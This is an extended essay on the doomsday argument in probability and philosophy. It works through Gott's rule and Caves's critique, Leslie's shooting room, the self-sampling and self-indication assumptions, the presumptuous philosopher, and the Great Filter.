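In late 1999 Caves emailed everyone in the physics department at the University of New Mexico to ask about their dogs. He compiled a list of the 24 dogs in the replies, with their names, breeds and dates of birth, and had it notarised. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked the six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour.

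If Gott's rule was right, he could expect to make $3,000 on the six bets together, with only an 11% chance of an overall loss. He declined, saying "I don't do bets." When Caves checked with the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died without doubling their age. Under Gott's rule, the chance of that was one in 64, but anyone who knows dogs would have thought it nearly certain.

Gott answered that the formula is meant for a random dog, or for all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. All 24 dogs were still alive four months later, so each had passed its lower limit, and only two puppies had any chance of passing their upper limit. Gott expected a final success rate between 92% and 100%.

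That defence of the formula is fair for the group as a whole, and Caves accepts it. In any group chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives. But Gott had forecast the futures of the Berlin Wall, *Cats* and our species one at a time, knowing how old each was. If half the dogs in a group will live to twice their present age, that doesn't give a twelve-year-old dog in the group any prospect of reaching 24.

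Caves traces the error to a missing factor in the Bayesian derivation. Suppose a factory starts equal numbers of two kinds of pump at random times. They look the same, but one kind runs for 10 hours and the other for 100. If you walk in and find a pump running, it is ten times as likely to be long-lived, because long-lived pumps run for ten times as long. You then learn that it is in its fifth hour. A short-lived pump spends a tenth of its life in its fifth hour and a long-lived pump a hundredth, so finding a running pump in its fifth hour is ten times as likely if it is short-lived. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even, as they were before you walked in.

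The same happens with any set of lifetimes. Finding the thing still going multiplies the probability of each lifetime T by T, and learning its age divides it by T. These factors cancel, so the only remaining effect is to rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age. On this analysis, Gott's rule holds when you don't know the thing's age, but you cannot use it to make a forecast without the age. Once you know the age, the forecast depends entirely on what you already believed about how long such things last.

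Where we have such beliefs, the rule can go badly wrong. It gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves also imagines a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the cell 30 minutes after a timer starts, and who wakes to find the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a 50% chance of surviving at least another 20 minutes, even though the gas is due in 10.

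### The defence from the geysers

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland side with Gott, with reservations. They imagine someone who has no idea how long geysers last visiting a park full of them on another planet. A clock beside one geyser shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a clock beside another shows 10 years. The visitor would not be very surprised to see the first stop, but would be astonished to see the second stop. So the visitor should expect the second to keep erupting for longer. They think this expectation is natural even without data on geysers, and disagree with the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that we should collect data first.

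Their justification for the 1/T prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If the visitor misread a clock, and "10 minutes" should have been "10 years", someone with no idea how long geysers last should keep the same numbers in the forecast and change only the unit. The forecast also should not depend on which day the visitor came. Jaynes proved that only the 1/T prior meets both conditions.

Caves had argued that this prior leaves out the extra factor of T. Monton and Kierland answer that the prior can describe the geysers erupting now rather than all the geysers there will ever be, in which case it already includes the factor. They add that using the factor means assuming that geysers start at random times. If we knew that every geyser that will ever exist is erupting now, we would have no reason to apply it.

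The first reply is very close to what Caves says. Caves calculates that Gott's rule follows if the prior for all things of a kind, past, present and future, is proportional to 1/T². Multiplying by T, to pick out those now in progress, gives 1/T. Both sides therefore accept Gott's rule when you know of no time scale that governs how long the thing lasts. They differ mainly over how often this happens, and only slightly, since Monton and Kierland concede that we nearly always know something about typical lifetimes and that the pure rule seldom applies.

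They defend a weaker claim, that greater age is often a reason to expect a longer future. This seems to hold for marriages, since a couple married for two weeks are more likely to part soon than a couple together for decades. For adults and old dogs, greater age is a reason to expect a shorter future. It also matters how you came across the thing. Gott would not use the formula at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Similarly, visitors who are taken by tour bus to watch a geyser start in the park will see its first few minutes however long it is going to last, so they learn nothing about its future from its being young.

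Gott's rule does not necessarily make people more pessimistic. Carter and Leslie start with your own prior and always shift it towards an earlier end, whereas Gott supplies the prior as well. Monton and Kierland observe that someone who saw almost no hope of intelligent life lasting a million years in total would become more hopeful by adopting Gott's rule, which puts the chance at 20%.

Whether the rule suits our own species depends on whether we are as ignorant as the visitor to the park. Gott is right that we have no data on other intelligent species, but we know roughly how long mammal species last and that some of the dangers are new. Our survival for 200,000 years is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes seldom wipe out a species like ours, but it is very weak evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century. The rule is at best a starting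 point for someone who has not yet considered this evidence.

### Applying the argument to itself

In 1997 Landsberg and Dewynne, who had earlier applied Gott's formula to the Conservative government, applied it to the argument itself. They treated the argument as a physical theory and held that every such theory is eventually refuted. Under Gott's rule, his four-year-old paper had less than one chance in a thousand of surviving criticism for another 5,100 years, while humanity had a 97.5% chance of lasting that long. The argument seems to predict that someone will refute it long before humanity dies out, and they saw a paradox in relying on it for predictions about anything after that refutation.

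Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, also called the argument self-refuting. But Monton later wrote the defence with Kierland, and in 2005 he added a note to the 2001 paper's web page saying that Gott was "mostly right".

Landsberg and Dewynne's use of the formula fails because it assumes that Gott's argument will be refuted and only estimates when. A sound argument will never be refuted. Pythagoras's theorem has been known for about 2,500 years, so the same reasoning would give it an even chance of being refuted in the next 2,500. Nobody believes this, because we can check the proof. We can also check Gott's reasoning, which is a far better way to judge whether it will last than looking at when it was published.

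## The objection that nobody was drawn at random, 1993 onwards

Gott counts years and Leslie counts births, but both treat your position as if someone had drawn it at random from all of human history, including the future. Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, calls this the argument's fundamental mistake. Genuine randomness is uncommon among people and animals, and we often mistake whatever is near at hand for a random sample.

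William Eckhardt, a commodities trader who also wrote on probability, raised the objection in the journal *Mind* in 1993. Eckhardt (1997), in *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday*, compares human births to a machine that ejects numbered tokens in order, one a minute, and stops after either 50 or 100. If you look after seven minutes, you will see token 7 whichever number the machine will stop at, so you learn nothing from the 7 about when it will stop.

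George Sowers adapted the story to the two urns in 2002. You take balls out of an urn one at a time and count them until your boss comes in and asks whether the urn holds ten or a million. You have counted seven. If the time of the boss's arrival does not depend on how many balls the urn holds, a count of seven is equally likely either way.

Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, replies that the result changes if the count is equally likely to stop at any number up to the urn's total. Stopping at seven is then as strong evidence for the small urn as drawing number 7 was. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, describes a machine that works this way. It picks a ball at random from the urn, then ejects the balls in order up to that number and stops. Stopping at 5 is strong evidence for the small urn, even though the balls come out in sequence.

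So the fact that people are born in order does not refute the argument. The relevant question is whether the stopping point depends on the total, and nobody has identified anything in human history that creates this dependence, as Franceschi's machine does.

*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a customer who takes ticket number 20 in a shop that has been open for a couple of hours and doesn't know when it closes. Trade is picking up so fast that another hour would bring about 20 more people, and a few more hours would bring hundreds. Should the low number make the customer expect the shop to close soon?

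In some towns, a low ticket number should raise your confidence that a shop closes early. Suppose half the shops close at five and restart their numbering each morning, while the rest never close or restart. The first kind issues 200 tickets a day, and the second issues 100,000 before it goes out of business. If you are equally likely to get any ticket your shop issues, getting number 20 multiplies the odds that it closes at five by 500. But if both kinds opened this morning and you always shop two hours after opening, you will get about number 20 in either, so the number is not evidence about closing time.

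The doomsday argument works only if our births are like the visit on which every ticket was equally likely. As far as we can tell from ordinary causes, they are more like the visit at a fixed hour, because your parents would have met when they did whether humanity had another century ahead of it or another million years.

### If everyone makes the same guess

In a 1998 paper, Korb and Oliver tried to refute the doomsday argument by looking at how often it gives the right answer. They held that a good method of inference should do better than a coin toss. If each person in a population of 1,000 concludes that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which they call a lousy track record.

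In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers that 501 correct guesses out of 1,000 is still better than a coin toss, and that Korb and Oliver chose a bet which the argument itself rates as only just worth taking at even odds. If everyone guesses that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 are right. At thirty times, 967 are. Korb and Oliver responded that a larger population would make the advantage in their own example as small as you like. This is true, but it is not a flaw in a method that is only supposed to be right half the time on that bet.

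They also argued that a sample of one person is too small to matter unless you consider only two possible totals, but their own figures show otherwise. They made every total from 1 billion to 2,048 billion equally likely, in steps of a billion, and gave the observer a birth rank of 60 billion. Dividing each total's probability by the total itself lowers the expected total from 1,054 billion to 562 billion, a fall of 47%. Bostrom gives the fall as 43% because he starts from 994 billion, which is the expected number of births still to come.

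One participant in the LessWrong discussion uses success rates like these to defend the argument. If every human who ever lives says "I am in the last 95% of humans", 95% of them will be right. You are a human, so if you say it, you have a 95% chance of being right.

The statement about the group is true whatever the total number of people, so it can't settle the matter. Saying you are in the last 95% is the same as saying the total is at most 20 times your rank. The table shows what happens under the two totals from Bostrom's earlier example.

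| | Total of 200 billion | Total of 200 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people who are right | 95% | 95% |
| Who is wrong | The first 10 billion | The first 10 trillion |
| Person number 117 billion | Right | Wrong |

If your rank is 117 billion, you are right if the total is 200 billion and wrong if it is 200 trillion, so your chance of being right is the probability of the smaller total. The 95% is the same for both totals, so it doesn't help you decide between them. For that you need a prior, and the dispute is over whether to divide it by N.

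*Doomsday* (2019), a critique of the argument, traces one of its flaws to this use of frequentist probability. A 95% confidence level describes how often a method succeeds over many trials. It need not be the probability that the method has succeeded in a particular case when you know more about that case. Caves relied on this difference when he picked out the old dogs.

Even people who accept the doomsday argument have to give up the step from a proportion of the group to an individual's probability. The philosopher Schwarz points out that someone who starts with all totals equally likely, then divides the probability of each total N by N, should think we are much more likely to be in the first half of humanity than in the second, even though half of all humans are in the second half by definition. If the possible totals run up to a million times our birth rank, the probability of being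 in the first half is 95%.

### Sober's demand for a process

*An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (Sober, 2003) treats random sampling as a factual claim that needs evidence. Leslie had already considered the objection that no deity drew our souls from an urn to give us our birth times. He replied that urns are useful for thinking about many things that involve no urn. For example, if Jim and Mike drive equally often, and Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike none, we can ask how likely it would be to draw Jim's ball twenty times in a row from an urn that holds one ball for each driver.

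Sober does not object to this and says that "some of my best friends are urn models". But the urn represents each driver's tendency to crash, and we know of nothing that has a tendency to place people at one date or another in human history.

Sometimes the evidence supports random sampling. A referee of Sober's paper looked at the 38 shows on Gott's Broadway list that had closed by the start of 2002 and found about what chance would produce. Gott's date fell in the first half of the run for 20 shows and in the second half for 18. When the referee divided each run into twenty equal parts, no part contained Gott's date for more than four shows.

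The same assumption implies that one in forty repressive regimes that reach the age of 50 will last more than another 1,950 years, and Sober doubts that anything like this happens. It also implies that older species tend to outlast younger ones, but the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that, within various groups of organisms, the extinction risk of a genus or family does not depend on its age.

Sober then proposes a test of Leslie's version, using several organisations that began at the same time and still exist. If your joining dates are like random draws from their whole lifetimes, Sober argues, the organisations you joined first should tend to close first. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later, so by this reasoning the numismatic association will probably close first. Sober sees no such tendency, and thinks there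 would be one only if joining an organisation did something like start a time bomb.

The test does not work, because random sampling predicts no such tendency either. Suppose clubs last for either 100 years or 1,000, you join each at a random moment in its life, and you look only at clubs you have joined that are still open after 80 years. The chance of having joined in any particular year is 1 in 100 for a short-lived club and 1 in 1,000 for a long-lived one. That ratio is the same for year 10 as for year 70, so you cannot tell from the order in which you joined them which will close first. Sober left out defunct organisations to keep the comparison fair, but this removes the effect the test was meant to detect. A better test would use clubs that have already closed and check whether your membership numbers are spread evenly over the clubs' total memberships.

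Sober's demand for a process doesn't depend on this test. Leslie can show that an urn is a convenient way to represent chance, but this doesn't show that chance played any part in when we were born.

### The shooting room

Leslie himself developed a puzzle in which the share of people killed is a bad guide to any one person's risk. One person enters a room, and someone throws two dice. On a double six, a gunman shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. On any other throw, everyone leaves safely and a new group ten times as large enters for the next throw. The question is how likely you are to be shot if you are in the room just before a throw.

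The chance of a double six is 1 in 36, or just under 3%. But whenever the game ends in a shooting, the last group makes up at least 90% of everyone who entered. If you think of yourself as a random entrant, your chance of dying seems to be 90%.

Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) conclude in *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets* that only the argument for 1 in 36 is valid in standard probability theory. A version with a limited supply of people shows where the other argument goes wrong. If there are at most three groups, 111 people in all, there is a 92% chance that nobody throws a double six and everyone goes home. On average, about 105 people enter each game and 2.9 of them die, which is 1 in 36. The 90% figure comes from looking only at games that end in a shooting.

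The 1 in 36 comes from the dice, while the 90% depends on an equal-chance draw from all possible entrants. With an endless supply of people, every game eventually ends in a shooting, so the 90% looks unavoidable. But the average number of entrants is then infinite, and standard probability theory does not allow an equal-chance draw from an infinite list.

The puzzle came up on an internet mailing list in December 1996. Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, called it an explicit counterexample to the doomsday argument. Hanson also noted that Leslie accepted this and replied that we don't know our own situation as well as the people in the room know theirs. In a later message, Finney (1996) accepted the answer of 1 in 36 for people who enter in a fixed order and know their place in it.

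We do know our place in the order of births, but Leslie is right that we don't know the odds of extinction. Hanson therefore considered a room where you don't know which dice rolls are fatal. It is equally likely that any double is fatal or that only a double six is, so the risk on a single throw is about 9.7%. Hanson thought that seeing how many people were in the room would bring back a probability shift like Leslie's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that the size of the crowd was irrelevant.

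If people enter in a fixed order, a large crowd suggests a lower risk. The game reaches the tenth group only after nine safe throws, which have a probability of 78% if only a double six kills and 19% if any double does. Someone in the tenth group should therefore think the milder rule four times as likely as the harsher one, and put the risk at 5.6%. This inference relies only on the ordinary evidence that earlier groups survived. Leslie's shift towards danger also requires assuming that you are a random draw from everyone who will ever enter, which is the premise in dispute.

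### Whether an open future matters

Leslie thought the shooting room differs from our case because nothing settles how the dice will fall until someone throws them. In a 1993 reply to Eckhardt, he had already called the objection from indeterminism "potentially much stronger". Eckhardt later asked how a random selection could give the right weight to people not yet born.

*Are we probably in the middle of humanity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two ways of putting you in a numbered box. In the first, God puts you in one of ten boxes at random while you sleep, then tosses a coin and makes almost a trillion more boxes if it lands tails. You wake in box 3. You had the same chance of being there whichever way the coin landed, so you learn nothing about the coin. In the second, God tosses the coin first, then puts you at random in one of ten boxes if it lands heads, or one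 of ten trillion if it lands tails. Waking in box 3 then favours heads by a trillion to one.

The post argues for the version in which the coin is tossed first, because there is already a fact about how many people will ever live. But even if the total is settled before you draw, your draw may not be evidence about it. In an example of Franceschi's, someone tosses a coin and puts ten numbered balls in an urn. You draw number 5. If the coin landed heads, they then add 990 more balls. The 5 is no evidence about the final total, because you could not have drawn any of the later balls.

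Determinism doesn't answer this objection to the doomsday argument. It would fix the number of future people, but those people still would not have been in the urn when you were born. The objection is easier to see if the future is open, because people whose existence depends on a coin that nobody has tossed can hardly have been in the draw.

Franceschi finds no objective way to choose between an urn that is full from the start and one that someone fills up later, and gives each a probability of one half. A further split, over whether a more advanced kind of human might succeed us, leaves a probability of only one quarter for a frightening outcome. This calculation treats an unchanged prior as good news, but someone who already thought extinction 90% likely would still think so after drawing from the urn that is filled up later. Giving the urns equal weight can also still raise the probability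 of extinction a lot. In Bostrom's example, it rises from 5% to about 52%, the average of the 5% prior and the 98% posterior.

The post that opened the 2026 LessWrong discussion makes the more sweeping objection that a random draw from all humans is not a defined operation until we are extinct, and that using one now would require knowledge of the future. Another participant replied that a prediction can be true or false even if nobody can work out which. That seems right, and the calculation requires no foresight. It compares how likely your rank would be if the total were 200 billion with how likely it would be if the total were 200 trillion. We can dispute these likelihoods, but we can consider them without knowing the actual total, just as you can for each urn without seeing inside it.

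### Souls waiting for bodies

Another participant in *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* thought that this kind of reasoning makes sense only if souls are separate from bodies and something assigns them to each other more or less at random. Without souls, there is no coincidence to explain. Someone lives early in history, and when that person says "I", the word refers to that person. "You" could not have been somebody else.

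Burock, who replaced the people in Leslie's emerald story with balls, makes a related charge of "implicit dualism". If the uncertainty is the same for balls as for people, either observers are special in some way that physics does not describe, or the problem is the general one of reasoning about something without knowing how it was selected. Burock thinks writers on the subject should choose between these positions.

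Bostrom calls the disputed premise the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. This is a rule about degrees of belief, so it doesn't require that anyone was actually drawn at random. Bostrom jokes that nobody believes in a "time-traveling quantum stork" that delivers people to random dates. If all you know is that a fraction p of your reference class has some property, you should believe with probability p that you have it too.

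For example, if Americans and Swedes are both in the class, then before considering any other evidence you should think you are more likely to be American than Swedish, because there are more Americans. Once you notice that you have a Swedish passport, you should conclude that you are Swedish. This reasoning doesn't imply that you might have been born as someone else, in Sweden or in the sixteenth century.

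This is a good answer to the charge about souls. If you hear that 2% of people carry a certain gene, you can start by giving yourself a 2% chance of carrying it without supposing anyone held a lottery for bodies. But you don't know whether you have the gene, whereas you have always known roughly when you were born. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) deals with this by imagining that you have forgotten your birth rank and then learn it. The order in which you receive evidence should not affect what you believe once you have all of it, so you should reach the same conclusion if you have known your rank all along.

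The rule about order is sound, but it does not determine what someone with amnesia should believe before learning their birth rank. Bostrom lets that person start from ordinary estimates of how long humanity will last. This assumes that existing is not itself evidence for a larger population.

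## Whether existing at all is evidence for a larger population, 1992 onwards

In 1992 Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, proposed a different starting point from the one Bostrom later gave the person with amnesia. A history with more people has more places that person could occupy, so on Dieks's view they should already think a large total more likely than ordinary estimates imply. Bostrom named this idea the self-indication assumption, or SIA. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

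*The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom's list of papers on the subject, says that Dieks was probably first but did not explain the idea very clearly. Dieks has since put the point in other ways. Dieks (2001) calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it only relates a prior to a posterior without telling us what either should be. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, argues that our ordinary judgements already reflect our place in history. On this view, when we put the risk of an early end at 5%, we rely on knowing that we live now. The 5% therefore already takes our birth rank into account, and dividing by N would count the rank twice.

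Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter of SIA" who would vigorously deny it. Bostrom has a point, because if 5% is the right probability for someone who knows their rank, Bayes' theorem determines what the person with amnesia should have believed before learning their rank, and SIA gives the same answer.

In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), Bartha and Hitchcock accept half of Carter and Leslie's argument. They agree that, given that we exist, our existing now is evidence that humanity will end sooner. But they argue that our existing at all is evidence that it will end later, and that in simple cases the two effects cancel.

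### Multiplying by N and dividing by N

Kopf and colleagues had already shown in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. They begin with P₀(N), the probability that a human history contains N people in total, whether or not you are one of them. They then assume that your chance of being somewhere in a history is proportional to the number of people in it. For someone who knows only that they exist, the probability of each total becomes

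P(N) = N × P₀(N) ÷ E

where E is the sum of n × P₀(n) over all possible totals n. Learning your birth rank R brings in the same likelihood as before, 1/N for every total of at least R. Multiplying the two gives

P(N) × 1/N = P₀(N) ÷ E

and since E is the same for every total, rescaling removes it. You strike out the totals smaller than your rank and otherwise keep the probabilities you began with.

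In Bostrom's example, the doomsday argument raised the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%. The steps are now as follows.

| | Total of 200 billion | Total of 200 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary estimate | 5% | 95% |
| After learning that you exist (multiply by N) | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After learning your birth rank (divide by N) | 5% | 95% |

Someone with amnesia who accepts SIA is almost certain that the larger total is correct. Learning their birth rank multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand, but this only brings its probability back to 5%.

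Kopf and colleagues compare this to a short road with 10 houses and a long road with 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is 99% likely to be on the long road. If you then learn that it is the third house from the north end of its road, both roads are equally likely, because each has only one house in that position.

The result holds as long as the chance of having a given birth rank is the same in every history long enough to include it, even if some ranks are more likely than others. Even this condition is unrealistic if we describe the observer fully. As Kopf and colleagues point out, someone who knows about nuclear weapons may be more likely to live in a history that those weapons cut short. But that is a reason to worry about the weapons that doesn't depend on treating anyone as a random draw.

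Kopf and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the doomsday argument. Anyone who starts with a probability for histories that already include them should still divide by N. But they think P₀ is the more natural starting point, because a theory of how civilisations rise and fall would give the probability of a history without reference to you.

Leslie had already considered and rejected this reply. Holding a lottery ticket can suggest that many were issued, because you would have existed even without one. He argued that existing is different, because we were never "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances would have been better the more bodies there were.

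Leslie's side faces a parallel difficulty. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Greenberg grants that the number of humans may have made no difference to your chance of being born, but says that in that case your position in history cannot be random either. Bostrom would answer that neither SIA nor SSA needs a real lottery. That answer defends SIA against the charge about souls just as well as it defends SSA, so it gives no reason to accept one and reject the other.

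### Possible people and actual people

The same cancellation occurs in Caves's pump example, where hardly anyone disputes it because the factory contains both kinds of pump. But there is only one human history, and the larger population in the formula may never exist.

When both populations exist, the two sides agree. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes an infinite cosmos in which a fair coin is tossed for each civilisation when it reaches 200 billion people. If the coin lands heads, the civilisation is destroyed at once, and if it lands tails, the civilisation grows to 200 trillion. If you know you are in one of these civilisations but not your birth rank, you should think yours is a thousand times as likely to be long-lived as short-lived, because most people live in long-lived ones. Learning that your birth rank is early then brings the odds back to even.

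Olum, a cosmologist, argues that we should reason the same way when only one of the populations will exist. In a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom also discuss, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people. Before you know your room number, Leslie and Bostrom put the probability of heads at 50%, while Olum puts it at 1%. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms raises the probability to 99% for Leslie and Bostrom and to 50% for Olum.

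Olum imagines a large pool of volunteers and two ways of filling the rooms. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks ten volunteers at random for heads or a thousand for tails. Being picked is then strong evidence for tails, and your low room number only cancels that evidence. In the second, the experimenter has promised you a place however the coin lands. Being there is then no evidence about the coin, so a low room number is strong evidence for heads.

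Olum thinks our existence resembles the first arrangement. The promise makes you special, since at most nine other people can have the same one. If the coin lands tails, the other 990 must have got in some other way. To apply the second arrangement to the real world, you would have to think that you were bound to exist but most other people were not.

This is a strong point against the promise, but the random pool is not a neutral model either. A volunteer who is not picked is still in a waiting room and could notice being left out. Nobody notices not having been born, which was the point of Leslie's remark about souls.

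Olum also finds it strange that the probability of heads jumps in Leslie's position. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number that you know. If heads would produce nobody, you can be sure the coin landed tails, but if heads would produce even one person, Leslie puts heads at 50%. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly as the number of people it would produce shrinks, to about one in ten billion for one person and zero for nobody. But the jump is a problem only if you already think that the number of people matters. If your existence shows only that somebody exists, it is natural for the answer to change abruptly between nobody and one.

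In another argument, Olum supposes that God's coin toss is a quantum event. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, so both groups exist and the doomsday shift disappears, but the shift remains on interpretations with a single outcome. Olum finds it odd that our risk of disaster should depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics. Bostrom and Ćirković welcome the connection in their 2003 reply, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, because it suggests that counting observers might one day help physicists tell the interpretations apart.

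### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, and all their evidence and theoretical arguments favour the two equally. The first theory predicts a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the second predicts one with a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to rule one of them out when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. The second theory predicts a trillion times as many observers, so by SIA it is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

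Dividing by N cancelled a factor like this in the doomsday calculation, but it can't here, because nobody knows their rank among all observers in the universe. Bostrom and Ćirković note that our rank among humans is no substitute. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tries to defend SIA by showing that the doomsday argument works even for people who do not know their rank. If it does, the two shifts should also cancel for the philosopher. According to Bostrom, Monton treats our coming from one particular region as evidence for the smaller universe. Bostrom objects that every observer comes from some region, so every observer would have this evidence whatever the universe's size. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, sides with Bostrom. The objection seems right, since a larger universe has more regions to come from.

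Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally likely. If a single agreed theory described many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, everyone would expect to be in a large one.

But Olum also suggests that we might distrust theories in proportion to the size of the universe they describe. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if the stranger offers ten million, so you must think a larger promise is less likely to be kept. Without a rule like this, a crank could claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes", and SIA would favour the claim strongly enough to outweigh any ordinary doubts.

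Bostrom and Ćirković answer that a scientific theory is simple when it makes few independent assumptions, not when it posits little matter. Cosmologists readily believe in an enormous universe, and most probably think it is infinite. In an earlier critique, *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković argues that the ten-million-dollar offer is worth paying a dollar for unless the stranger gives some other reason for suspicion.

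Bostrom and Ćirković then change the story so that Olum's rule no longer helps. The two new theories agree on the size of the universe, but in one of them observers are a trillion times more densely packed. The philosopher bets on the crowded theory, risking ten thousand dollars to win one thousand, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. Because the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, the philosopher still thinks the crowded theory is a million times as likely as its rival and bets again.

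This is meant to look foolish, and it does. The philosopher could still learn from experiments, because a second loss would bring the odds to even and a third would put them at a million to one against the crowded theory. The story also stipulates that the philosopher loses, which the philosopher would have given only about a one in a million chance, nearly all of it from a misleading result. The remaining objection is that someone who has done no physics starts with such extreme odds.

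Olum could instead penalise theories in proportion to their number of observers. That would deal with both versions of the story, but it would also cancel SIA everywhere and so bring back the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that SIA is a "blind alley" and that a better theory can avoid both SIA and the doomsday argument.

Ćirković also discusses an example from Leslie. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik had proposed that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the Galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance, which Leslie thinks clearly supports Marochnik's theory over the view that planets form everywhere. Under SIA, the two theories end up equally probable, because they predict equally many observers where we are. Olum replies that the Sun's position does support Marochnik's theory, but that the theory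 started out much less probable because it allows so few observers. Ćirković objects that this assumes SIA, and that passing a test should count more for a theory that could so easily have failed it.

Ćirković also worries that SIA would lead astronomers to favour theories in which nearly every star has planets, and cites early evidence that stars with planets are chemically unusual. Later surveys weakened this example by finding that planets are very common, though astronomers learned this from observation, not from SIA.

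### Infinite populations

If a theory implies infinitely many observers, multiplying its prior probability by N gives it infinite weight, so SIA makes an infinite universe certain unless its prior probability is exactly zero. Bostrom raised this on a mailing list in 1998, and Hanson replied that "probability one" would be more accurate than "certain". The philosopher in Bostrom's story gets finite odds, a trillion to one, only because Bostrom specified that both universes are finite.

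Multiplying the prior by N can fail even if every possible total is finite. A prior proportional to 1/N² is a proper probability distribution, but multiplying it by N gives 1/N, and the sum of 1/N over all totals is infinite. The person with amnesia therefore has no well-defined belief about the total. Someone who knows their birth rank can skip this step and use P₀ with the totals below that rank removed. The reply to the doomsday argument therefore still holds, but it can't be explained as one shift exactly undoing the other.

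Comparing two infinite universes is harder still. Ćirković points out that an infinite universe in which civilisations arise at random would contain infinitely many of them, including copies of ours, so SIA could no longer be used to favour the theory with more observers. SSA fails too, because an equal-chance draw from an infinite class is impossible. Ćirković suggests comparing the number of observers in a given volume of space. This makes the theories comparable but favours absurdly crowded universes, unless physical limits, such as the energy that thinking beings need, give those universes a low enough prior probability.

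Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, accepts the conclusion that infinitely many people exist. He also argues that SIA favours the hypothesis that every possible person exists, because you would then be certain to exist. He notes that some philosophers already hold views that would make this true, such as David Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are real. This shows that the conclusion is coherent, but the conclusion also makes SIA far more ambitious than a correction to the doomsday argument.

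### The filter ahead

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that SIA still leads to a kind of doomsday conclusion, though by a different argument. We see no sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, so something must usually stop lifeless planets from producing them. Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter. We may already have passed it, if life or complex cells hardly ever appear, or it may still be ahead of us, if civilisations like ours are common but seldom develop much further.

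Suppose there are a million suitable planets, and the filter is equally likely to be early or late. If it is early, one planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and that civilisation spreads through space. If it is late, all million planets produce civilisations at our stage, but only one spreads. A distant astronomer would see the same thing either way. But if the filter is late, a million times as many civilisations are in our position, so under SIA a late filter is a million times as likely as an early one. Our chance of spreading through space therefore falls from about one half to about two in a million.

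The cancellation does not help because birth rank only offsets the number of people who come after us in our own civilisation. Given all our evidence, SIA favours whichever hypothesis puts more people in our exact position. A single human history has one person with our birth rank whether it is short or long, while Grace's late-filter scenario has a million, one on each planet.

The filter need not be extinction, since civilisations might survive for a very long time without spreading into space. But it would be unsettling if a principle that people adopted to avoid one gloomy forecast led to another.

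Adelstein accepts that SIA favours late filters, all else being equal, but gives several reasons why we may not be doomed. Civilisations that get through the filter might run vast simulations of earlier life, adding many observers who seem to be at our stage. And if infinitely many people exist wherever the filter lies, its location doesn't affect their number. This second reply is too strong, because it would also stop us using SIA to choose between most other theories about the universe. If we instead compare observers per unit of volume, as Ćirković proposed, we reach Grace's conclusion again.

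*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) makes a related argument from the fact that we see no other civilisations, although SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe. It suggests that supporters of SIA need some mechanism that suppresses observers, and that this indirectly supports its own model, in which destructive "infections" do so. It acknowledges that the conflict is not yet severe, because searches for alien civilisations have covered very little of space.

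### Presumption on both sides

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued at length for SIA over SSA in 2021, and again in his 2022 doctoral thesis at Oxford. He argues that SSA can be just as presumptuous. If both theories in Bostrom's story put Earth at the exact centre of the universe, SIA gives no reason to prefer either, because each puts equally many observers there. Under SSA, a random observer is a trillion times less likely to be at the centre of the more populous universe, so SSA favours the smaller one by a trillion to one, again without an experiment.

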